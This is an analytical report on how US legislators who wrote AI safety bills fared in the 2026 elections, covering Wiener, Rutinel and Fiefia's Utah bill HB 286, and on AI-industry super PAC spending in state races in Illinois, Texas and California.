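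On 13 October, Zhou (2026) reported in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, citing Punchbowl News, that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. Together with the $500,000 from earlier in the year, that makes about $3.5 million. The $3 million may have gone to Abundant Future or to another committee. Zhou noted that it could exceed everything Chan's own campaign had received.

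Chan conceded on 4 November. Wiener led 55 per cent to 44 with about 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* (Torrez and Seldon, 2026). Chan expected the gap to narrow significantly as counting continued.

In that early count, both candidates were 14 points above their June shares, so Wiener still led by 11. The November electorate was different, and Chan might have gained ground without the late money. But Wiener was already well ahead before Public First's $3 million arrived, and his lead did not grow afterwards, so there is little reason to think the money decided the race.

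### Why the industry may have left Wiener alone

The Information reported in June that the rival AI networks were not opposing each other in any race outside New York. In California, Leading the Future backed Republican Jay Obernolte in the 23rd District, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026), and its Democratic arm spent nearly $600,000 supporting Congressman Jimmy Panetta. Meta had announced that its political money was for state contests, and Wiener was running for federal office.

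Neither Leading the Future nor Meta appears to have explained why it stayed out of Wiener's race. The simplest inference is that he was hard to beat. Advertising changes fewer votes when people already know the candidate, and almost everyone in San Francisco knew Wiener. Bores was much less familiar to voters in Manhattan.

The industry also had no attractive alternative to Wiener. If he had lost, the seat would have gone to Chakrabarti, who had a plan for public ownership, or Chan, who wanted to stop data centre construction. The lack of an alternative cannot be the whole explanation, because Leading the Future attacked Bores even though Lasher also supported a moratorium.

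Timing may have mattered more by the autumn. The campaign against Bores had caused a backlash inside OpenAI, and attacking another legislator who wrote a safety law would have revived the controversy. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Leading the Future supported general election candidates mostly in safe seats. The super PAC still had more than $30 million, so a lack of money was not why it stayed out of the San Francisco race.

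Whatever the reason, the decision weakened the network's warning to other legislators, who could see that Wiener had run for Congress without an industry attack even though he had written the country's most disputed AI safety bill and its first frontier safety law.

### The technology money behind Wiener

Wiener's critics made technology money an issue without help from Leading the Future. Redmond (2026), in *Chan and Wiener will face off in November*, called him a corporate Democrat backed by the technology and property industries. Chan's spokesman, Ian Krager, told 48 Hills (2026), the progressive news site that Redmond founded, that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI".

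Krager was responding to a chatbot that Wiener's campaign had created to parody Chan. Pelosi criticised the chatbot and the campaign soon withdrew it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to replace Pelosi enters the AI group chat* (2026). The episode gave Chan's campaign a chance to link Wiener's donors to a technology that many voters disliked.

The more serious criticism concerned taxes. Wiener opposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires and a San Francisco tax on companies whose chief executive earns more than 100 times as much as the median worker. Chan and Chakrabarti supported both. Larsen had spent $700,000 against the city tax, and he and his company, Ripple, had each spent $5 million against the state tax. SEIU California, a large union, withdrew its endorsement of Wiener over the issue.

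Jeremy Mack of the Phoenix Project, which tracks corporate money in San Francisco politics, told The Intercept that Larsen and Tan probably regarded their support as "political investments that they expect a return on". Wiener said he opposed the state tax because California already relied too heavily on income taxes from wealthy residents, which rise and fall with the economy.

When critics brought up his donors in the past, Wiener replied that he and his wealthiest supporters "have agreements and disagreements". He often cited his AI bills as evidence that he was willing to confront corporations. One of those bills had angered Tan, who later gave to Abundant Future anyway.

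This answer is a good one on AI, since Wiener wrote a bill that some of his donors opposed and wrote another after the veto. It works less well for Larsen, who wants AI regulation, and it does not address the taxes, on which Wiener and his donors agreed. He had opposed a business tax in 2018 but supported San Francisco's first tax on high executive pay in 2020. The donors may have influenced him, or they may have chosen a candidate whose views on housing and taxes were already close to theirs.

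Public First's support made the accusation easier to believe. Gazetteer SF described the group as an Anthropic-funded PAC. Anthropic had banned the use of its gifts in elections, so the money must have come from other donors, but voters could not find out who they were. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this secrecy as inconsistent with the group's demands for openness from AI companies.

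### Colorado's AI law and the race in the 8th District

Colorado's 2024 AI law deals with discrimination by automated systems that make or help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It does not require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, so it is not a frontier AI safety law. But it is one of the laws the industry means when it complains about a patchwork of state laws. NDTV Profit counts Rutinel among the architects of the country's most sweeping state AI laws.

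Rutinel, 31, was appointed to a vacant Colorado House seat in Adams County in late 2023. He ran against Shannon Bird, a more experienced former state representative, in the Democratic primary on 30 June. The two agreed on nearly every issue, according to KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). Rutinel argued that a district where about 40 per cent of residents are Latino should have a Latino representative.

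Rutinel raised more than $4 million, nearly twice as much as Bird. Groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million to help him, and a PAC funded by Larsen spent $980,000. Women Vote, the super PAC of the women's political group Emily's List, spent about $1.3 million on ads attacking him. Colorado Politics' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Colorado’s 8th CD Democratic primary* (2026) reported that Rutinel won with just under 60 per cent of the vote to Bird's 36 in early returns.

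AI money therefore helped Rutinel's campaign but made up only about a quarter of the outside money that supported him. Nearly all of the AI money came from Larsen. The Information put all AI super PAC support for Rutinel at $1 million the week before the primary, so Public First could have contributed very little by then. NDTV Profit lists him among the candidates elected with Public First's help, so Public First may have given more later.

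In the general election, Rutinel beat Gabe Evans, the Republican incumbent, by about 56 per cent to 41 in the early count, the widest margin in the district's short history. The winners in 2022 and 2024 had each won by less than one percentage point, and super PACs spent more than $32 million in the district in 2026, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026).

Miller and colleagues say that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign, but it is much less prominent in local coverage. In his victory statement, published in Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue* (2026), he said that families had decided the election over the cost of groceries, petrol and healthcare. His record on AI may have mattered more to donors and national reporters than to voters in Greeley or Commerce City.

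Evans's attacks are more informative. He accused Rutinel of trying to ban oil and gas, gas stoves and meat, and told voters that their families' safety was at stake. Denver7's *Democrat Manny Rutinel unseats Rep. Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th Congressional District* lists border security, public safety and living costs as Evans's main themes. Evans had the money and a strong incentive to talk about the AI law if he thought it would lose Rutinel votes.

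Rutinel also adjusted his platform for the district, retreating during the primary from banning fracking, cancelling all student debt and supporting Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance. KUNC does not list AI regulation among the positions he abandoned. That suggests he thought it was safe to keep, though he may have expected few voters to care about it.

### How their races differed from New York's

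The vote shares for Wiener and Rutinel are from early counts.

| | Bores, New York | Wiener, California | Rutinel, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the state legislature before 2026 | 3 years | 9 years | 2 years |
| Voters he already represented | Part of the Upper East Side | San Francisco, the same city as the congressional district | One state House district in Adams County |
| Main opponent | Co-sponsor of the same AI law | Supporter of AI regulation and a data centre moratorium | A Democrat who agreed with him on most issues, then a Republican |
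| Reported AI industry money against him | Over $8 million | None | None |
| Reported money for him from groups that favour AI regulation | About $19 million | About $3.5 million | About $1 million by June |
| Result | Lost the primary by 4 points | Won, 55–44 | Won, 56–41 |

Wiener had an advantage over Bores because San Franciscans had been voting for Wiener for 16 years. Bores had to introduce himself to most of Manhattan while a super PAC paid to shape voters' first impressions of him. Rutinel won without long experience or a large local base, but no AI group tried to influence how voters first saw him.

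Local technology donors had also supported Wiener's housing bills for years, so Larsen and Tan had reasons unrelated to AI to help him. Tan backed him despite disliking one of his AI bills. Bores received money from AI workers too, but most of the outside spending for him came from groups that had sided with him in a fight over regulation. Legislators who write AI bills in states without a large technology industry may have neither kind of donor nearby.

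Every leading candidate in the final contests in San Francisco and Manhattan wanted AI regulation, so voters could not use either election to reject it. Colorado's race was between the parties, but AI was not one of the main issues between Rutinel and Evans.

The Democratic wave explains much of Rutinel's victory. The margin moved about 16 points towards the Democrats from 2024, in a year when the party also won a Senate seat in South Carolina and the governorship of Texas. The wave cannot explain Wiener's win in the same way, because his opponent was also a Democrat. He more likely won because voters knew him, his campaign had money and most local party leaders supported him.

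The two victories are good evidence that a legislator can write an AI law without losing votes, at least where Democrats are strong and nobody spends heavily on attacks. Legislators considering such a law can also lower their estimate of the chance of being targeted, since the industry attacked only one of these three authors. But the victories are weak evidence that writing one is safe, because they don't show how many votes Wiener or Rutinel would have lost to an $8 million campaign.

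Wiener's case is not much comfort to a little-known legislator either. If Leading the Future spared Wiener because he was too popular to beat, its next target is more likely to be, like Bores, a bill's chief sponsor whom most voters do not yet know.

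## Utah: Doug Fiefia loses a bill and wins a state Senate seat

Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, was the chief sponsor of HB 286, a frontier AI safety bill. The pressure on him came from the White House rather than a super PAC, although he looked easy for one to intimidate as a new legislator little known outside his suburban district. In February 2026 President Trump's staff told a Republican leader in the state Senate that they opposed the bill, and the House never took a final vote on it. Four months later Fiefia beat an incumbent Republican state senator with almost 70 per cent of the primary vote.

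### What HB 286 required

The bill set almost the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as the California and New York laws. Its revised text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required developers above both thresholds to do much the same things as in those states, including publishing a safety plan, summarizing risks before each release and reporting regularly on models used internally.

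Fiefia added a section on children. It would have required a large developer to publish a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least one million monthly users and was likely to be used by minors. The plan would have had to explain how the company would assess and reduce the risk of the chatbot treating a child in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress.

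The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy by the same deadlines as in California, but for a broader list of incidents. The list included theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk. The maximum fines matched New York's, with a limit of $3 million for a repeat violation. The bill also protected whistleblowers, with remedies that included double back pay, according to the Better Utah Institute.

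A company that already complied with California's law would have needed to do little more than write the child protection plan and report a few more kinds of incidents.

### How the bill died

Fiefia introduced HB 286 in January. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified for it at a House committee hearing on 27 January, according to KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol*. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members not voting, according to the committee chair's record (Hawkins 2026).

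On the House floor, Fiefia told members about a teenager who, he said, had used an AI chatbot to learn how to end his life. He accused the company behind it of releasing it two weeks early to beat a competitor. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which put it on hold.

The White House put its opposition in writing on 12 February, in a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo went to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill*. White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and urged him not to advance the bill.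 A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one official said there was nothing Fiefia could do to make him happy.

Accounts conflict on whether the memo came before the House set the bill aside. Utah Public Radio placed it a few days before, but two legislative trackers, FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and PRIA (2026), date Snider's motion to 5 February, a week before the memo. If they are right, the memo cannot have caused the pause. The private conversations may have, because they began at about the same time. The memo probably made it harder for the House to take the bill up again. On 6 March, the House struck the bill's enacting clause, which formally ended it.

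The House does not seem to have turned against Fiefia or against AI rules in general. On 20 February, eight days after the memo, it passed another of his bills, HB 438, with 68 votes, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). That bill would have regulated companion chatbots, for example by requiring them to make clear to minors that they are not human. It failed to pass the Senate, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the bills that died on 6 March. HB 286 might therefore have failed in the Senate even without the White House's opposition. But HB 286 had left committee with no votes against it, and Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, responded to the memo by saying that AI "regulation should be left to the states", according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026).

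A White House official told Axios that the administration supported child safety and had never told a state that it could not protect children. Conservative supporters of HB 286 disagreed. The Institute for Family Studies' *The White House is wrong* (2026) accused the administration of breaking an assurance that Trump's executive order against state AI laws would not affect child safety rules. HB 286 also dealt with catastrophic risk, and the White House could have objected to that part alone without breaking the assurance. But Axios' source said the White House did not ask Fiefia to remove that part or make any other changes.

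### Who supported the bill

Later in February, the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, spent a few thousand dollars on digital billboards at four locations in downtown Salt Lake City, according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill*. One, addressed to Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, read "Stay away from our AI transparency bills". About a dozen child safety organisations wrote to Utah's legislative leaders in support of HB 286. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reported that 50 Republican state lawmakers sent Trump a letter in early March objecting to the pressure on Utah and other states.

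Others saw the bill as the work of the left. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reported that the advocacy group Encode AI gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on 14 January, shortly before he introduced HB 286. Encode then paid for polling on the bill and for mass text messages that blamed "an unelected White House bureaucrat" for trying to stop it. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, helped commission the polling and hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican speaker of the Utah House, as a lobbyist.

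The Examiner traced much of Encode's funding to philanthropies run by liberal donors and found that several of its staff had worked for Democrats, one of them for Scott Wiener. The head of the Secure AI Project had worked for seven years at the main philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor.

Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied that the group is nonpartisan, noting that it had worked with Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration to pass a federal law against sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said his group supports legislators of both parties, and that 91 per cent of Republicans and 91 per cent of Democrats backed HB 286.

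The Examiner's reporting is good evidence that groups with liberal donors helped promote the bill and may have helped write it, since Billen said that Encode works with policymakers to "help craft smart policy". But the reporting is weak evidence that Fiefia got his views from them. He had managed a team at Google that helped companies adopt an early AI model, and he told the AP that what he saw there disturbed him (*Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, 2026). The bill also had conservative defenders with no obvious reason to help Democrats, and the Examiner itself published one of them in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*.

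The polling is more suspect because the bill's advocates paid for it. A national Quinnipiac poll cited by AP found that roughly nine in ten Democrats but only six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement in AI. Most Utah Republicans may well have liked HB 286, but the 91 per cent figure probably overstates how firmly they supported it.

### The challenge to Dan McCay

Fiefia gave up his House seat to run against State Senator Dan McCay, who had been in the legislature since 2012. In *2 sitting GOP lawmakers battle each other in Utah Senate primary*, McCay told KSL that he learned of the challenge late in 2025, several weeks after Fiefia had agreed to endorse him. Fiefia's challenge therefore began before the White House intervened and cannot have been a response to it.

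Fiefia made AI a central theme. When a dozen Republican activists met in Riverton in April, he raised it before immigration or water and told them it was "going to be our biggest fight". Asked about defying Trump, he said that Republicans should defend states' rights even when their own party held the presidency. He added that he agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes, but not with wanting "zero regulations on AI".

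McCay was glad that HB 286 had failed. He told AP that it went well beyond child safety and "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business". The bill did cover more than child safety, but its main duties would not have applied to a typical Utah start-up, which falls below both thresholds. His objection is stronger if he meant that large developers might avoid the state, although they already faced similar rules in California.

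Axios reported that Fiefia also campaigned against money from AI super PACs and technology billionaires, but it did not identify any committee that had spent money against him. No report describes an AI committee spending for or against either man. The two main AI networks spent more than $1.3 million in Utah in June, but on congressional primaries, including Public First's support for Representative Celeste Maloy, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Based on the press reports, AI committees probably stayed out of the state Senate race, but confirming that would require checking Utah's own campaign filings, where any such spending would appear.

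Fiefia said that institutional donors stayed away because many organisations will not fund challengers to incumbents. Encode, which gave $10,000, was an exception. Fiefia said he relied on small community fundraising, much of it among Polynesian Utahns.

Fiefia won nearly 59 per cent of the delegates at the party convention in April, just short of the share that would have avoided a primary. He won the primary on 23 June with 7,038 votes (69.5 per cent) to McCay's 3,088 (30.5 per cent), according to the *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026).

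### Other reasons McCay lost

Two other prominent Republican incumbents lost the same night. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, won only 34.1 per cent in a three-way race, and Representative Trevor Lee lost to a former mayor. Damon Cann, a political scientist at Utah State University, attributed Adams's defeat to the Stratos data centre, a huge and unpopular project that Adams had helped to approve. In KUER's *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary* (2026), Cann explained McCay's defeat differently, saying that some voters resented his part in designing a new state flag, and that Fiefia was energetic, popular, and already represented some of the same area in the House. Cann did not mention Fiefia's AI bill.

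McCay blamed the cost of petrol and groceries. He also said in the Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) that constituents disliked his bill for about $1 billion in subsidies to professional hockey in downtown Salt Lake City, outside his district. The Tribune cited a 2024 survey in which 71 per cent of Utahns agreed that the state's politicians were too beholden to special interests and ignored the will of the people.

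General anger at incumbents cannot fully explain McCay's defeat, because it did not extend to members of Congress. Jason Perry of the University of Utah described the night to FOX 13 News as "federal stability, state level disruption". Data centres cannot explain much of the defeat either, since McCay had criticised tax incentives for them and Fiefia supported them under some conditions.

Fiefia said that the subjects he heard about most were affordability, growth and protecting children online. AI was therefore part of his campaign, mostly as a child safety issue. No published poll measured how many voters chose him for that reason. He won by 39 points, so he would probably have won without the issue. His victory suggests that defying the White House on AI did him no serious harm, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so won him votes.

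### Why the White House could stop the bill but not its author

To stop HB 286, the White House had to persuade only the few legislative leaders who decide which bills come to a vote. A short memo and some conversations could do that without changing voters' minds. The White House acted while Fiefia's bill was still in the Utah House and spent almost nothing, whereas Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores after New York's legislature had already passed his bill.

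About 10,000 Republican voters decided the primary. The result showed that Trump's opposition to a bill did not by itself turn Republican voters against its sponsor. It did not show what would happen if a president tried to end a Republican's career over AI, since KSL and the Tribune mention no endorsement of McCay by Trump in their accounts of the race.

Fiefia's win offers some reassurance to other Republican legislators who fear for their seats. But legislators also have less to gain from sponsoring a bill if party leaders will not let it pass. A Republican confident of re-election may still decide not to spend a session on a frontier AI safety bill that the White House has called unfixable.

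### The November election

Fiefia led his Democratic opponent, Dane Anderson, by 10,468 votes to 8,317, or 55.7 per cent to 44.3, in the first count, according to the Daily Herald's *Preliminary results emerge in Utah County-area legislative races* (2026). KPCW's *Election results certified for Utah blue wave* (2026) reported that Utah Republicans lost 16 seats in the state House and two in the Senate. Two Republican senators from nearby districts, Brady Brammer and Keith Grover, had 56 and 54 per cent in the same count as Fiefia. His share was ordinary for the area, and there was no sign that his position on AI helped or hurt him with the wider electorate.

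He told Axios after the primary that he would continue to work on AI in the Senate, where he takes office in January 2027. In November he told KSL that parents "shouldn't have to fight billion-dollar companies alone to protect their children". The White House would find it harder to oppose a bill limited to child safety, given its public assurances, but such a bill would leave out the duties on catastrophic risk that made HB 286 a frontier AI safety bill.

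## Illinois, Texas and California: spending on state legislative seats

Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on Congress. AI money in state races came mainly from Meta and Google and had passed $20 million by August 2026, according to a Tech Oversight Project count cited in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The candidates Meta backed mostly lost in Illinois in March, but candidates backed by technology companies did much better in California in November. No committee appears to have attacked a candidate in these state races for writing a frontier AI safety bill.

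### Meta's four candidates in Illinois

Making Our Tomorrow, Meta's committee for supporting Democrats, spent about $750,000 on four candidates for the Illinois House in the primaries of 17 March 2026. According to IPM News' *Super PAC scorecard*, only Paul Kendrick, who ran for a Chicago seat, won. The other three lost badly to opponents with far less money.

The table's figures come from *Money can't buy me love* by the Illinois columnist Rich Miller (2026). The sums combine the candidates' own funds with reported outside spending for them. Adam Braun's result comes from an incomplete count.

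| Meta's candidate | Money behind the candidate | Result | Winner | Money behind the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Andrade, incumbent | More than $2 million | Lost, 56–44 | Miguel Alvelo-Rivera | About $268,000 |
| Aja Kearney | $752,000 | Lost, 59–41 | Cleo Cowley | About $108,000 |
| Adam Braun | $1.2 million | Fourth of five, with 11% | Demi Palecek, with 42% | About $161,000 |

Meta spent $96,000 on Kearney, which leaves about $650,000 for the other three. How much it spent on Andrade and Braun is unclear because Rich Miller combines its spending with that of other groups. Andrade received more than $840,000 in outside support from Meta, the betting company DraftKings and a group called Common Ground Collective. DraftKings and Meta together spent $474,000 supporting Braun, and DraftKings spent another $310,000 attacking his opponents.

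Rich Miller explains the three defeats without mentioning AI. Alvelo-Rivera, an immigrant rights organiser, had many volunteers and the support of the Chicago Teachers Union. He also told voters that Andrade had misrepresented him as a supporter of the federal immigration agency. Palecek, a member of the National Guard, had said she would refuse to deploy to help that agency. Braun's past work as a DraftKings lobbyist hurt him with voters who dislike lobbyists. Cowley campaigned hard and had help from a state senator and an effective ad by a group that supports charter schools.

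For comparison, American Future PAC, funded by the sports-betting rivals DraftKings and FanDuel, spent more than $2.5 million in ten Chicago-area legislative races and won seven. The candidates it backed who lost were Andrade, Kearney and Braun. Meta therefore probably did badly because it picked weak candidates, not because voters turned against anyone it supported. Bad luck could also explain much of Meta's record, since it covers only four races.

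Neither Miller nor IPM News connects Meta's choice of candidates to a particular bill, including SB 315, the Illinois frontier AI bill. The defeats are therefore little evidence of how risky it is to sponsor such a bill. They do suggest that Meta's support is a weak reward for legislators, since Andrade was a sitting legislator with seven times his opponent's money and still lost by 12 points.

### Two Illinois legislators who ran for Congress

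State Representative La Shawn Ford had supported bills to regulate AI and cryptocurrency. In March he won the Democratic nomination in the 7th Congressional District, where Representative Danny Davis was retiring. The crypto super PAC Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). At least four other political groups also opposed him or helped his rivals.

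IPM News wrote that Ford won comfortably, while Rich Miller wrote that he won narrowly. Ford's victory shows that a state legislator with a record of regulating technology can win a congressional primary despite a multimillion-dollar attack. Davis's endorsement probably helped him, so the result does not prove that voters rewarded him for that record.

State Senator Robert Peters, who had supported regulation of cryptocurrency, finished third in the 2nd District. Fairshake spent about $817,000 against him, but he was so far behind that the ads may not have changed the result. A group linked to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC also spent nearly $4.4 million supporting the winner, Donna Miller.

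The Intercept reported that Fairshake targeted Ford and Peters, who had voted for consumer protection rules on cryptocurrency. The attacks could still make other legislators more cautious about regulating technology companies in general, but the main AI networks spent their money elsewhere.

Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, spent $1.4 million supporting one of Peters's rivals, Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against Jackson, and he came second. His criminal record gave opponents plenty to use against him, so his defeat is weak evidence about AI's influence on voters. Peters also lost, despite Public First's spending. Brown reported that both AI groups opposed progressives who wanted relatively heavy regulation of technology.

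Think Big also spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, who won the nomination in the 8th District. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future congratulated her and said his group looked forward to working with leaders who would "prioritize innovation over doomerism", according to ArcaMax. Other groups spent much more to support Bean, including $3.9 million from a group linked to AIPAC and $557,000 from a Fairshake affiliate. These primaries mattered more than usual because none of the open House seats in Illinois looked competitive in November, according to Roll Call's *Big spenders have mixed night in Illinois as progressives mostly come up short* (2026).

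### Meta's Republicans in Texas

Forge the Future, Meta's committee for Republicans, spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries before the 3 March vote. Meta had given it $1.365 million in February alone, according to Texas Scorecard's *Meta-backed PAC pumps over $1.2 million into Texas Republican primaries*. It spent about $495,000 supporting Kelly Hancock for comptroller, the official who collects the state's taxes. Several state Senate candidates were also among the main beneficiaries.

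The comptroller does not vote on legislation, so electing Hancock could not directly stop an AI bill. The committee's first ad for him praised his efforts to keep taxes low and did not mention AI or data centres, according to the Houston Chronicle's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026).

Trent Ashby, a member of the Texas House, was one of the state Senate candidates. Leading the Future endorsed him on 23 April, seven weeks after the primary, so he must have either won the nomination or reached the May runoff. Hancock, the candidate Meta spent the most on in Texas, lost the Republican primary to Don Huffines.

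Meta owns data centres in Texas, so it has a direct business interest in the state's legislature. The Texas Tribune reported that the leaders of both chambers had made data centres a priority for the 2027 session, amid concern about the state's water supply. A friendly state senator could help Meta with water and electricity rules even if Texas never considered another bill on catastrophic AI risk.

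### California's more successful committees

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California legislative races in 2026, most of it through three committees. At least nine Democrats backed by business groups won seats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the Capitol* (2026).

| Committee | Main donors | Spending on legislative races | Purpose |
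|---|---|---|---|
| Grow California | Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper | $24 million | To elect moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones |
| California Leads | Meta and Google | $17 million | Also favoured moderate Democrats, but backed some Republicans |
| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, or META California | Meta | $2.6 million | To elect candidates of any party who support the technology industry |

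Grow California and California Leads accounted for 30 per cent of all independent spending on the state's legislative races, in a record year. That implies that all interests together, including unions, property companies and casinos, spent about $137 million.

META California supported five Democrats, and at least three won: Andrae Gonzalez and Annalisa Perea in the Assembly, and Scott Sakakihara in the Senate. Most of the money went toward supporting Sakakihara, a former Palantir executive. The results don't show that Meta's ads decided these races.

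The best evidence that the money changed a result comes from Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Ada Briceño, a labour leader, had endorsements from the state Democratic Party and Senator Bernie Sanders. In April her campaign's polling put her well ahead of Mark Pulido, a city councilman. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June primary, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Briceño did not get past the primary, and Pulido won the seat in November.

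Briceño blamed the outside spending for her defeat. She is not a neutral source, and campaigns tend to publicise only favourable polls. But the spending was very large for one Assembly seat, and it came between her poll and the vote. Casino companies spent only $500,000 defending her, and Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000.

The imbalance was similar in Senate District 26 in Los Angeles County. Sara Hernandez had $9 million in outside support, including $4.6 million from Grow California, and beat the environmental advocate Sarah Rascón. Committees backed by nurses and environmentalists spent about $450,000 supporting Rascón. The two candidates disagreed on healthcare and new development. Besides the outside money, Hernandez had the endorsement of the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas.

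Spending may also have backfired in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, where Grow California spent millions opposing Jackie Elward, who wanted moratoriums on "anything related to AI". Its preferred candidate, Eric Lucan, was trailing a week after the November election. David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State University, told the Los Angeles Times that the attacks had made Elward better known and that dislike of technology money had hurt Lucan, even though he disavowed the money. This is the clearest sign of backlash in a state legislative race, but it rests on one expert's reading of a single contest.

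It is unclear how many candidates the committees supported, so their nine victories do not establish an overall success rate. California Leads also backed three Republicans who lost: Senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and a state Senate candidate, Ed Musgrove. The Democratic wave probably hurt all three. The wave cannot explain the wins over other Democrats, so races like Pulido's and Hernandez's are more useful evidence about the money's effect.

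### How much Meta took back

Before November, Meta recovered $25 million of the $65 million it had given to super PACs, leaving about $40 million. The American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million of its $45 million in July and August, and the California committee returned $3 million of its $20 million in August, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The outlet described the $65 million as spread across four super PACs, which makes it less likely that Meta had committed $130 million in total.

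A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them. The company may have been disappointed by its results in Illinois, worried about publicity, or found few races worth entering. In WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, had called the industry's new political spending "a real experiment" in whether money could sway races.

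The threat to legislators depends on their believing that Meta will spend whatever it takes, and the refunds make that harder to believe. By contrast, after California Leads' victories in November, its strategist, Nathan Click, said "we aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028". California legislators therefore have more reason to expect another expensive campaign than legislators in states where only Meta's own committees were active.

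### Leading the Future's state endorsements

Leading the Future planned from the start to run both state and federal committees, according to Future Caucus' *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*. Its first state legislative endorsements went to 18 Republicans in eight states, none of which were among the four states where it had planned to begin. The Hill's *Pro-AI network Leading the Future wades into first set of state legislative races* (2026) reported that a Democratic slate would follow soon, but in mid-August Jenkins still listed only the 18 Republicans.

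The network thus endorsed nobody in the two states that had passed frontier AI safety laws, where Democrats control the legislatures. Its list included Daniel Perez and Matt Hall, the speakers of the Florida and Michigan houses. A speaker strongly influences which bills reach a vote, so a good relationship with one may be more useful to the industry than several ordinary seats.

The list also included Dan McCay, the Utah senator whom Doug Fiefia challenged. Leading the Future thus sided against Fiefia, the author of a frontier AI safety bill, two months before the primary. The endorsement does not show that the network spent money on the race, and it was announced as part of a national slate, without the kind of public campaign the network had run against Alex Bores. McCay then lost heavily, so other Republican legislators have little reason to fear an endorsement of an opponent on its own.

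Leading the Future also backed candidates for governor. It pledged $5 million to Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running in Florida, and spent $800,000 supporting Ty Masterson, the president of the Kansas Senate, who won his party's nomination. A governor can veto a bill that the industry failed to stop in the legislature, so money spent on one governor's race may help the industry more than the same amount spread across dozens of legislative races.

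Donalds did not clearly share the network's position on AI. He had signalled support for Florida governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights, which failed in 2026. Public First also ran ads for Donalds, praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Each network may have interpreted his views as supporting its own, or both may have wanted good relations with the front-runner.

Apart from those ads, Public First's reported election spending went to races for Congress. Its nonprofit says it strongly supports the work of state legislatures, but a legislator attacked in a statehouse race has less reason to expect Public First's help than Bores did. Larsen, who helped Bores in Manhattan, was one of the main funders of the opposition to union-backed Democrats in California.

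### What a dollar buys in a statehouse race

Meta spent $96,000 on Kearney, nearly as much as all the reported money behind Cowley, who beat her. WYSU reported more than $29 million from AI and technology groups in Bores's Manhattan race, about 300 times what Meta spent on Kearney. Meta spent an average of about $190,000 on each of its four Illinois candidates, while Leading the Future spent more than 40 times that against Bores.

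The difference is similar in Texas, where Public First's side spent $1.49 million supporting a single congressional candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Meta spent less than that on a statewide office and several state Senate seats combined.

The same spending can have more effect in a state legislative race than in a congressional one, partly because the districts are smaller. An Illinois House district has about 109,000 residents, compared with about 760,000 in a typical congressional district, so a committee needs far fewer leaflets and phone calls to reach everyone. Vavreck and Sides's findings also suggest that ads sway more voters in less prominent races.

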